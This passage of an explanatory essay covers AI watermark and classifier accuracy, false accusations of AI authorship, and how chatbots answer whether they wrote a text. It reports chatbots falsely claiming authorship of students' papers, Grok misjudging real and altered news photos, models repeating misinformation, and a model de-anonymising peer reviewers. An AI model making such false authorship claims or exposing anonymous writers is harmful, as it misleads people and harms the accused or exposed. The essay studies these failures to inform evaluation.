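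They also proved that OpenAI's published method, which adds up the token scores, is not the most efficient. As a text gets longer, the method's chance of missing the watermark falls more slowly than it could. They describe a better test that uses the same scores and doesn't need to know how much someone has edited the text. OpenAI might therefore detect more watermarked text without changing the watermark, though results about very long texts may not apply well to a 400-token passage.

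Detection also varies by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official languages of the European Union, and measured how often the detector found the watermark in the answers. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages with rates below 60%, which raised those rates. English was one of the 24 languages, so its rate was at most 69%, compared with 80% for psychology passages. The watermark may be easier to detect in psychology passages, or the answers in the language test may have been shorter.

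### From an error rate to a probability

A detection result changes a suspicion according to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the model wrote the text ÷ chance of this result if it did not)

A positive result on a 200-token passage is 80 times as likely if the passage is AI-generated as if it isn't (80% versus 1%), so it multiplies the odds that the passage is AI-generated by 80. If the suspicion beforehand was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds become 80 to 9, or about 90%.

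Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. A detector flags 80 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 that students wrote, so about 90% of the flagged essays are ChatGPT's. Now suppose a university has 10,000 essays, and ChatGPT again wrote 100. At the same error rates, the detector flags 80 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 that students wrote, so only about 45% of the flagged essays are ChatGPT's.

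The table applies the rule to several of OpenAI's detection rates, always with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Passage | Marks found | A 10% suspicion after a positive | A 1% suspicion after a positive | A 50% suspicion after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 400 tokens | 95% | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Psychology, 200 tokens | 80% | 90% | 45% | 17% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 88% | 40% | 26% |
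| Romanian, before strengthening | 42% | 82% | 30% | 37% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 65% | 15% | 46% |

How much a positive result proves depends more on the prior suspicion than on the length of the passage. An editor who already has a reason to doubt a writer, as *Wired*'s editors eventually did with Margaux Blanchard, can learn a lot from a positive. A university that runs every essay through a detector may start with a suspicion of 1% or less, in which case more than half of its accusations will be false. Repeated testing also makes a false accusation more likely. If each essay has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, an honest student who submits 20 over a degree has an 18% chance of at least one.

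A watermark detector can calculate how rarely unmarked text would score as high as the text being tested. Anthropic describes its watermark as a way to determine "the likelihood that Claude was involved" in a text, but the detector alone cannot determine this, because it also depends on how likely Claude's involvement was before the test.

A teacher who gets one positive can test a second piece by the same student. If the probability of AI use was 1% before testing and 45% after the first positive, a second positive raises it to over 98%, provided false positives on the two pieces are independent. With a watermark they roughly are, because human writing matches the key only by chance. With a classifier they may not be, because a writer whose style triggered one false positive is likely to trigger another, so a second positive adds much less.

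Checking a text with more companies' detectors makes a false positive more likely. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. It would check a text for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. If ten companies each allowed a 1% false positive rate, about 9.6% of honest texts would match at least one detector. A positive from any of the ten would raise a 10% suspicion to only 49%. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each company would have to allow only one false positive in a thousand honest texts, and would then miss more of its own text.

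### Why a negative result cannot show that content is genuine

With an 80% detection rate, a negative result lowers a 50% suspicion to 17%. If someone has replaced a quarter of the words, it lowers the suspicion only to 46%. The person reading the result rarely knows how much the text was edited. Someone who expects a check has a reason to edit heavily, so a negative result is least informative about the people most likely to be hiding something.

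Both calculations also consider only whether one company's marked model wrote the text, while a teacher usually wants to know whether any AI did. Suppose that 40% of the AI-written essays at a school come from a marked version of ChatGPT and the rest from models that OpenAI's detector cannot recognise. The detector would then catch about a third of the AI-written essays, and a negative result would lower the probability that AI wrote an essay only from 50% to about 40%.

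A check for marks comes back negative for both a genuine photograph and a picture from a generator that adds no mark, so it can't tell them apart. OpenAI warns that even its own content can come back negative, for example if it predates the marks, came from an unsupported product, or is a very short audio clip.

OpenAI publishes detection rates for text, but neither its help page nor its developer guide gives any for images or audio. A newsroom that gets a negative result for a photograph should become somewhat less suspicious, but even for OpenAI's own generator, it can't calculate whether a 50% suspicion should fall to 5% or 45%.

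### Genuine content with an AI mark

Even a perfect detector can mislead, because the calculations so far concern whether an AI tool was used on an item, while most people want to know whether AI generated it. In 2024, Meta started putting "Made with AI" labels on Instagram and Facebook pictures whose metadata recorded an AI tool. The labels soon appeared on real photographs, including one of a basketball game by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who told TechCrunch he suspected Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

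Reporting that AI generated a picture, when a watermark shows only that an AI tool processed it, can cause many errors. Suppose that, of 1,000 disputed pictures, an AI tool generated 100 and cameras took 900. Photographers used the tool to sharpen 45 of the real ones, which left its watermark in them. A detector that finds 80% of watermarks will flag 80 of the generated pictures and 36 of the sharpened photographs. It would be correct to report that an AI tool processed all 116, but reporting that AI generated them would be wrong for 36, nearly a third.

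In less than a year, OpenAI has weakened its claim about what a positive result from its checker means. When OpenAI launched the checker in May 2026, its example result confirmed that a picture was generated with OpenAI tools, and the company presented the checker as a way to help answer the question "Was this generated with AI?" By August, an OpenAI help page said a positive meant the content was "generated by, or exported from" the company's tools. The current page refers to "content processed by OpenAI tools" and adds that a watermark does not show whether the model was editing something the user had uploaded.

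The new wording is accurate, but "processed" could mean that AI sharpened a news photograph or that it invented one, and an editor most needs to know which. Content Credentials can sometimes show this. OpenAI reports them as detected only if the signed record includes an AI-generation action, whereas for a watermark it reports only that the pattern is present. An editor may therefore learn more from the original file than from a screenshot. Anthropic's wording is less consistent. Its announcement refers to Claude's involvement in a text, while its help page has the heading *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*.

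A watermark in one section of a text can make the whole document test positive. ArentFox Schiff notes that the signal grows with the amount of text the tool rewrites, and that a mostly human passage can still be flagged. Under the simple Gumbel-max scheme, an unwatermarked report of 2,000 tokens scores 2,000 on average, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 2,106. If a model rewrites one 400-token section, and 240 of those tokens are even choices between two words, the expected score rises to 2,120. The detector will then flag the report more than half the time, although a person wrote four-fifths of it.

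Testing the report in five separate blocks would show where the rewriting happened. It would also increase the chance of at least one false positive to about 5%, unless the company raised the threshold for each block.

In the reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe, someone adds an AI mark to a genuine picture to deceive people. The 1% false positive rate doesn't apply here, because it measures how often unmarked content matches by chance. A picture marked this way will test positive nearly every time.

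The best protection is to test the earliest copy anyone can find. If the photographer's original has no mark and the version spreading online has one, somebody added it later. If only the later copy is available, a positive may come from a harmless edit, a malicious one or a generator, and the editor needs other evidence to decide which.

Attackers can also do more than edit content. Puccetti concludes that people can forge the kinds of mark that survive heavy editing and can easily remove the kinds they cannot forge. Published error rates don't cover the risk when someone has a strong motive to frame another person or hide a fake, because testers measure those rates on content that nobody has tampered with in this way.

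### A still picture used to check a video

In an October 2026 fact-check of the bear cub clip, Lead Stories drew a stronger conclusion than its detection result supported. OpenAI's Verify page does not accept video, so Lead Stories uploaded a thumbnail image, and Verify found a SynthID watermark. The article said the mark had been "embedded in the video when it was made with OpenAI tools".

The result supports the narrower claim that an OpenAI tool probably processed the image that Lead Stories uploaded. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora, and lists no watermark for video, but it does mark still images. Someone could plausibly have made a picture of the bears in ChatGPT and animated it with another company's software, in which case OpenAI's tools did not make the video. Someone could also have made or retouched only the thumbnail with an OpenAI tool.

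The second possibility could also arise with a genuine video. If a bystander filmed a real rescue and a page that reposted the clip used ChatGPT to brighten its cover picture, the cover could test positive even though the video was real. Lead Stories almost certainly reached the right verdict, since the scene is implausible and the classifier Hive Moderation rated a nine-second clip as 92.7% likely to be AI-made. But the watermark on one image does not establish which company's tool made the footage.

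The site could have tested several frames from different moments and recorded where each came from. If all of them had carried the mark, a retouched cover would have been a much less plausible explanation. The site could also have checked the video for Google's watermark in the Gemini app and submitted the soundtrack to OpenAI's tool, which works best on audio of 10 to 60 seconds. Whatever those checks found, the report should have named the file the tool examined.

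Hive's score of 92.7% means that 92.7 in every 100 such items are AI-made only if the developer has calibrated the tool that way, and then only for a particular mix of real and fake items. Suppose the score were correct for a mix that is half AI-made. In a collection where only 5% of clips are AI-made, a clip with the same score would have about a 40% chance of being AI-made. Fact-checkers usually pick clips that already look suspicious, so the chance is probably higher for their clips, but it can't be read directly from Hive's score.

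### How well classifiers do in independent tests

AI detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with the open-source RoBERTa on a large collection of human and AI-written text that varied in topic, length and AI model. The commercial detectors did better than RoBERTa, and Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives. Its accuracy largely held on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text that "humanizer" programs had reworded to avoid detection. The other detectors' results on such text varied from case to case.

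Jabarian and Imas also proposed a fair way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. The user sets a "policy cap", the highest rate of false positives they will tolerate, and then measures how much AI text each detector catches without exceeding it. Under a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram detected AI text accurately. A 0.5% cap is strict for a classifier, but it would allow up to 50 false accusations in 10,000 honest essays.

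On this evidence, the best classifier does better than a watermark on short and reworded passages, where watermarks are weakest. But a classifier's error rates are known only from past tests. Jabarian and Imas published their results in August 2025, so they could not test models released since.

Pangram claims even lower error rates. According to Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, the company says it wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, about one passage in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI text. If those rates held for every kind of writing, a positive result would raise the probability that a text was AI-generated from 1% to 99.6%.

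Detectors' error rates do not hold for writing that a person and a chatbot produced together, because flagging such text as AI-generated is neither clearly a false positive nor clearly correct. Ronacher, a programmer, describes a long message that the investor David Sacks posted on X in September 2026. Within minutes, readers had asked Pangram about it, and the tool rated it entirely AI-generated. Sacks replied that AI detectors were bogus. Ronacher observes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram rates their posts 100% AI even though they don't feel that AI wrote them.

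Both sides could be partly right about such a post, as in Bologa's example of the analyst whose report a chatbot reworded. Pangram is meant to recognise mixed authorship, and its developers train it both on human texts that a language model has partly edited and on new texts that a model has written about the same topics. But it rates the wording, so a low false positive rate on purely human text doesn't help readers decide whether Sacks's argument was his own.

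People writing in a second language face a different risk, that a classifier will mistake their unaided prose for AI output. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of them but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only about 12% of them on average.

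Even if a detector caught every AI-written essay, a false positive rate of 61% would mean that a flag raised a 10% suspicion only to 15%. Those seven detectors are now old, and Pangram may not share their bias, but a low average false positive rate doesn't rule it out. Suppose second-language writers wrote 5% of the texts in a test collection, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their work but only 0.01% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 0.51%, almost low enough to meet the strict cap that Jabarian and Imas used.

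### What evaluators should measure and publish

Error rates for a text watermark still come mainly from the company that runs it. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 idea led to many of today's schemes, told EUobserver he was "gratified" by the EU law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective tools for detecting marked text (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). OpenAI is working with researchers at Cornell University, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia on the limits of its text watermark. Researchers who work with the company could publish the error rates that teachers and editors need.

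The most important figure is the false positive rate on genuine content, and evaluators should report it separately for content made without AI and content that AI has lightly edited. For the first group, they can use text written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and photographs that they take themselves. Some of the text should be private writing that was never online, because a classifier's developer may have trained it on old text from the web.

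For the lightly edited group, evaluators can use the company's own tools to make a typical small change to the same items, such as correcting the spelling of an essay, translating it, or sharpening, cropping or resizing a photograph. A positive on these items may be technically correct, since a tool did process them. It still belongs in the published results, because many users will take it to mean that AI made the item. Comparing the two groups would show how much each kind of edit raises the rate of positives.

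Separate results for each language, length and file format would let people look up the figure that fits their case. For classifiers, evaluators should also report results separately for native and second-language writers. OpenAI's chart of 24 languages is a useful start, but it covers only answers that came straight from the model. It shows how often the detector catches marked text in each language but gives no measured false positive rate for genuine text.

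Each rate should come with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sampling. OpenAI used 500 prompts per language. If each prompt produced one passage, the 42.2% for Romanian has a 95% interval of about 38% to 47%, and the 69.0% for Spanish has one of about 65% to 73%, so the gap is real. A sample of 500 is far too small to check a false positive rate of 1%. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 of 500 genuine passages, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%.

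Evaluators can work out how many items they need from a simple rule. If a detector makes no mistakes on n genuine items, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

Showing that a false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 genuine items without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000. Confirming a rate as low as Pangram's 0.0041% would take over 70,000 such items, and confirming it for second-language writers would take over 70,000 items written by them.

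Testing 24 languages at three lengths, with untouched and lightly edited versions of each, requires 144 groups, or 432,000 passages at 3,000 per group. Running a detector on that many passages is easy, but finding enough genuine writing in Maltese or Irish may be hard. Evaluators who cannot find enough should publish the small sample with its wide interval, rather than merge it with samples from larger languages where the detector may do better.

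Evaluators also need to test how often a detector misses a mark after a file has been handled in ordinary ways. They could send a marked picture through the main messaging apps, take a screenshot of it, and compress it as a social network would. They could replace a tenth and then a quarter of the words in a marked passage, as OpenAI did, and also translate it and cut it into short extracts. They can publish how often attempts to forge a mark succeeded without describing the methods.

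Evaluators should test detectors at the threshold the company applies in practice, and publish the raw counts, the test date and the detector version. A teacher could then do the odds calculation, starting from a level of suspicion that fits the school. A company could also do the calculation for teachers by adding a small table to each result, showing how a positive or negative would change an initial suspicion of 1%, 10% or 50%.

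Outsiders could start testing images and audio now. OpenAI considers requests from provenance researchers, newsrooms and regulators for higher limits on its checking service, and it stores nothing that testers upload unless the law requires it. A university group with a higher limit could submit 3,000 of its own photographs, then the same 3,000 after sharpening them with an AI tool, and publish how many images the service flagged in each set.

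## Should a model say whether it made something?

Many people who doubt an essay or a news photograph never run a detector. They show the item to a chatbot and ask whether AI made it, or whether the chatbot itself did. The answer is only as good as the evidence the model has, and that differs between four situations:

- The item is part of the present conversation, such as a paragraph the model wrote two replies earlier.
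- The model can run a detector or search a record, and it reports the result.
- Somebody pastes in an item from outside, and the model has nothing to go on except the item itself.
- Somebody asks the model to put its name to a work as the author.

### Why a chatbot's "yes" proves little

Chatbots usually don't remember what they have written, though people who paste in an outside item often assume they do. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so writing an essay leaves no trace in them. In a new conversation, the model receives the text of that conversation and the company's standing instructions, but not an essay it wrote for someone else last week. Some chatbots have a memory feature that copies in notes from the same user's earlier chats, but not from other people's. The company may still have the essay on its servers, but finding it would require a record search. *AwarenessBench*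 (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes 600 questions on self-recognition and calls the task "amnesic" because a model can use only the statistical patterns of a text, not any memory of writing it.

When a teacher asks a model whether it wrote an essay, the model generates its answer as it does any other text, by choosing tokens that its training has made probable. Both "Yes, I wrote that" and "No, I didn't" are plausible answers, and the model doesn't look up the essay to check which is true.

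In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University-Commerce, copied his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, Inside Higher Ed reported. He tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT said it had written every one, according to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023). He told the class that everyone would get an "incomplete" and that those who had used the chatbot would get a zero. Reddit users then asked ChatGPT the same question about Mumm's own writing. Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism* (2023) describes screenshots in which ChatGPT said it had written his email to the students and the abstract of his doctoral dissertation.

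Asking twice did not protect Mumm from error, because whatever made the first "yes" likely made the second one likely too. The early reports exaggerated the consequences. Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody failed the class or missed graduation, that it had cleared several students, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. A chatbot that always answers yes will be right about any student who did use it, but it will also answer yes for an honest essay, so by Bayes' rule its answer should not change how strongly the teacher suspects a student.

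### Chatbots as judges of news pictures and fiction

Chatbots also misjudge pictures and videos, both real and altered. In August 2025, Grok told users that a photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza came from Yemen in 2018, although a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken it that month. In March 2026, it wrongly called Netanyahu's café video a deepfake. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph real. The picture was supposedly from the dinner that Donald Trump hosted at the White House for Xi Jinping. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini accepted it as genuine, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was too little evidence to decide.

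The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. So publishing a correction does not guarantee that a chatbot will repeat the correct information.

With fiction, there may be no correction to find. In May 2026 readers suspected that Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, was AI-made. The literary magazine *Granta* had published the story. Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, said it had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-made. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", then suggested that a few passages might be a human core that somebody had expanded with AI. Rausing allowed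 that the accusation might reflect AI bias.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, talked to the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. In its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), it said it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) dates that statement to 22 June, a month after the accusation. Nazir's story went on to win the overall prize. The Foundation had better evidence than a reading of the finished text could provide, because drafts can show a story changing over weeks. A writer who keeps no drafts would have had little evidence to counter Claude's "almost certainly".

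### Can models recognise their own writing?

A model's verdict on an outside text would be more useful if models could recognise their own style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by giving three models pairs of summaries of the same news article, one written by the model under test and the other by another model or a person. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it almost never claimed to have written it, even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed too many. Teachers and editors nearly always have a single text, so the results for single summaries are the relevant ones.

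In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Tim Davidson and colleagues borrowed the idea of the security question. Each model wrote questions that it might use to identify itself, a panel of models answered them without knowing the purpose, and the model that wrote them then had to pick out its own answer. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models showed no consistent self-recognition and instead picked the answer they perceived as best.

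A larger test had a similar result. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then answered yes or no to whether it had written each text. Nine in ten texts came from other models, so answering "no" every time would have scored 90%. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never answered "yes". GPT-5's reasoning included the line "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of ten, they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. They named a GPT or Claude model in at least 94% of their answers.

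*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. The study tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and computer code, and varied how the texts were presented. Models were more accurate with pairs of texts than with single texts. With pairs, a model's answer to "which is yours?" closely followed its answer to "which is better?". Models therefore did well against weaker writers but fell below chance against stronger ones, whose text they claimed as their own. Models still showed some real recognition, since the trend lines put 21 of 23 model set-ups above chance against a writer of equal strength.

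Until recently, models were poor at recognising their own writing, and many were poor at recognising AI writing in general. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages, cut them to 25 words, and asked models whether a human or an AI had written them. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative than their verdicts. Opus 4.6 gave a randomly chosen AI message a higher rating than a human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on how the question was worded.

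Laubrock then trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six open-weight models. It separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. He tried to fix this by training a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Training a chatbot to judge the authorship of one kind of writing could therefore make it worse at judging another.

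The newest models do far better with longer English texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, a preprint dated 1 December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 36,000 documents, with no tools, web access or reference texts. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written documents, as many as Pangram, the commercial detector with the best record in earlier tests. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.06%. Desai and colleagues say that *Granta* "was not naive, but just a few months early". They include employees of Pangram and Google DeepMind.

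The same study also tested whether five models could tell which lab's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 59%, so this skill still varies widely between leading models.

### What a good score would justify

Even a model that recognises its own text far better than chance cannot truthfully say "I wrote that" from the text alone. Suppose GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy had held for single texts, so that it claimed 73.5% of its own and wrongly claimed 26.5% of everyone else's. If a teacher thought there was a 10% chance that GPT-4 wrote an essay, a claim from the model would raise that to only about 24%.

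The strongest models of late 2026 have more trouble with text by one model that resembles another's. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. If an editor thinks a text is equally likely to come from Claude or Kimi K3, and Opus 5.5 answers "Claude", the probability that Claude wrote it rises only from 50% to about 52%. The models can't identify particular versions either. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An answer of "Claude" therefore shows, at most, that the wording resembles a Claude model's.

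It also doesn't establish what the person contributed, although that may be changing. Desai and colleagues asked the models to judge separately who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly credited a human with the ideas 99% of the time when AI had only written or polished the prose. That could help an analyst who did the research and let a chatbot reword it. But when AI had supplied both the ideas and the prose, Fable 5.2 still credited a human with the ideas about 11% of the time, so a student who only typed in the question would sometimes get credit too.

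The same skill can also reveal who wrote an anonymous text. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it named the reviewer for 55% of them. The models rarely refused such requests. A company that encourages its chatbot to guess where a text came from therefore puts anonymous writers at risk, as a public record search would.

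A company could instead build a detector out of the model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, ran one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles back through four small open-weight models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. Without seeing the article, the classifier ranked a model's own summary above a human one at least 98.6% of the time. The chatbot could run this detector as a tool and report the result, which would have a known error rate. But the detector needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested this version only against human writing, so it might well mistake a similar model's text for the model's own.

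A model has better evidence about the current conversation, because the software marks which turns are the user's and which are the model's. The exception is a prefill, which is text that a developer inserts at the start of the model's reply. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B could often report that somebody had prefilled its answer. The model appeared to compare the answer with a topic it had settled on while processing the question. By altering the stored record of the question, the researchers could make the model report a prefill that had never happened, on all eight topics they tried. The model's report is therefore useful, but anyone who controls the software can manipulate it.

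### Running a check and reporting the result

A chatbot with access to a watermark detector can check content without having to recognise it, as Google's Gemini app does with SynthID. When Google launched that check in November 2025, it said Gemini would also use its own reasoning in the answer. This can give the user helpful context, but only if the reply separates the model's reasoning from the detector's result. Otherwise somebody may mistake the model's opinion of a strange-looking hand for a watermark result.

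A chatbot that correctly detects an AI watermark can still make a false claim if it says that AI generated the picture. In late 2026, a photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football on television with his father contained an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the watermark came from digital changes to parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy, and that a version without AI was later available.

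### Never, only with support, or as a guess

The companies' general rules for their models allow several policies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches the evidence. It also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. That second rule is about who is speaking in the conversation, so it gives Claude no reason to say it wrote an essay that somebody pastes in.

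The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked possible answers in 2024 from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in October 2026, but the ranking is a useful way to think about guesses. Its weakness in a dispute over authorship is that it ranks answers from the point of view of the person asking. When a model wrongly tells a teacher that an essay is probably AI-made, the mistake harms the student, who isn't in the conversation. A hedged wrong answer is therefore worse here than for most questions, particularly if the teacher forgets the hedge.

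One policy is for a model never to say whether it made something. This would have prevented the accusations at Texas A&M University-Commerce, and it is easy to train and check. But a model that drafted a letter five minutes ago misleads the user if it says it cannot tell who wrote it, and a screenshot of that reply could help somebody disown the letter. The policy would also stop the model from reporting a watermark result.

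The opposite policy is to let the model give its best estimate and state its confidence. Desai and colleagues make the strongest case for this, finding that several models now match a leading detector and cost less. Judging 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. If a chatbot refuses to answer, a teacher may turn to a worse classifier.

Those results came from a long, structured prompt that made each model list its evidence before giving a verdict, on documents averaging about 750 words. They may not hold when a user types "did you write this?" under a paragraph. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 5% of recent news articles that Pangram rated human received an AI verdict, though newer models may have written some of those articles. The relation between stated confidence and accuracy also varies by model. When Desai and colleagues asked for the names of human authors,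 Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% on public texts and was right 27% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest confidence of the five models but had very low accuracy.

The middle policy seems best for claims of authorship, so a model should say it made something only when the visible conversation or a tool supports this. Whether a text reads as AI-written is a broader question, closer to a classifier's job. A model could reasonably answer it once its developer has measured that version's error rates with the product's actual prompt and the model can give them to the user. Without those measurements, the model can point out features of the text but should not judge who or what wrote it.

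### A reply for each situation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a cover letter, rewrites the opening, pastes the letter back and asks who wrote it. A good reply would be: "I drafted the second and third paragraphs earlier in this conversation. The opening is different from my draft, so someone else seems to have changed it." The user can check this by scrolling up. If a developer may have prefilled the model's turns, the model should instead say that the text appears in the conversation as its own.

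For a photograph like Khanna's, a chatbot with a detector could answer: "I found a watermark in the file you uploaded, so an AI tool processed at least part of this image. The mark doesn't show whether AI invented the scene or only made a small edit, such as blurring a face. If you can find the original, I can check that too." If the detector found nothing, the reply should add that another company's AI could still have made the picture. If the check failed to run, the chatbot should say only that.

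A model asked Mumm's question should say that it can't tell and suggest better ways to check than asking another chatbot. It could answer, "I can't tell you whether I wrote this essay. I can't see other people's conversations, so a yes or no from me would be a guess, and it wouldn't be fair to use it against a student. You'd learn more from the document's version history and from asking the student to explain the argument."

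Requests for a byline need the most care, because people can later cite the byline as evidence of who made the content. Suppose a press officer pastes in a genuine leaked memo and asks the model to add the line "Written by ChatGPT". Adding it would create a false claim that AI wrote the memo. The model could reply: "I didn't write this memo in our conversation, so I won't add a line that says I did. If you used an AI tool on it, I can help you describe which tool and what it changed." If the model did draft the text, it can confirm this and suggest a note such as "drafted with ChatGPT and edited by the press office". It should not add "no AI was used" to something it has just written. The publication decides whether to list a model as an author, since a person has to answer for the content.

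### Testing a model for false claims and false denials

An evaluator should measure two error rates separately. The false claim rate is the share of other writers' texts that the model says it wrote, and the false denial rate is the share of its own texts that it says it did not write. Overall accuracy hides both. In Bai and colleagues' test, for example, a model could score 90% by always saying no. The evaluator should count "I can't tell" as a third answer.

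The texts should come from the model under test, an older model from the same company, a lookalike such as Kimi K3 for Claude, and people. Evaluators can match topics the way *AwarenessBench* does, by giving the model the first 128 characters of a human text to continue and pairing the result with the original continuation. They should also match the texts for quality, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models claim the better text as their own. As with detectors, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 texts from each source.

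The evaluator should put each text into a fresh conversation, with the memory feature off, and vary the wording of the question. They could ask neutrally who wrote the text, then press for a confession ("You wrote this, didn't you?") in a second conversation and for a denial ("Please confirm that no AI wrote this") in a third. If the answer changes to match the wording, it isn't evidence about the text. Asking each question ten times would show how often the model contradicts itself, but the evaluator should still count ten answers about one essay as one essay.

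A model that always says "I can't tell" would make no errors on these texts, so the evaluator also needs conversations in which the model can tell. The model could write a paragraph, discuss something else for several turns, and then be asked who wrote the paragraph. In half of the trials, the user would change a sentence or paste in somebody else's paragraph before asking. "I can't tell" counts as a false denial when the model's own unaltered paragraph is visible in the conversation.

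If a model has a detector, the evaluator can replace it with a dummy and choose whether the dummy returns a mark, no mark, or an error message. The model's reply should match the result and mention the result's main limit. The software logs each tool call, so the evaluator can count how often the model reports a check it never ran. In a separate run, the evaluator should remove the tool and still ask for a watermark check. The only correct answer then is that the model cannot run one.
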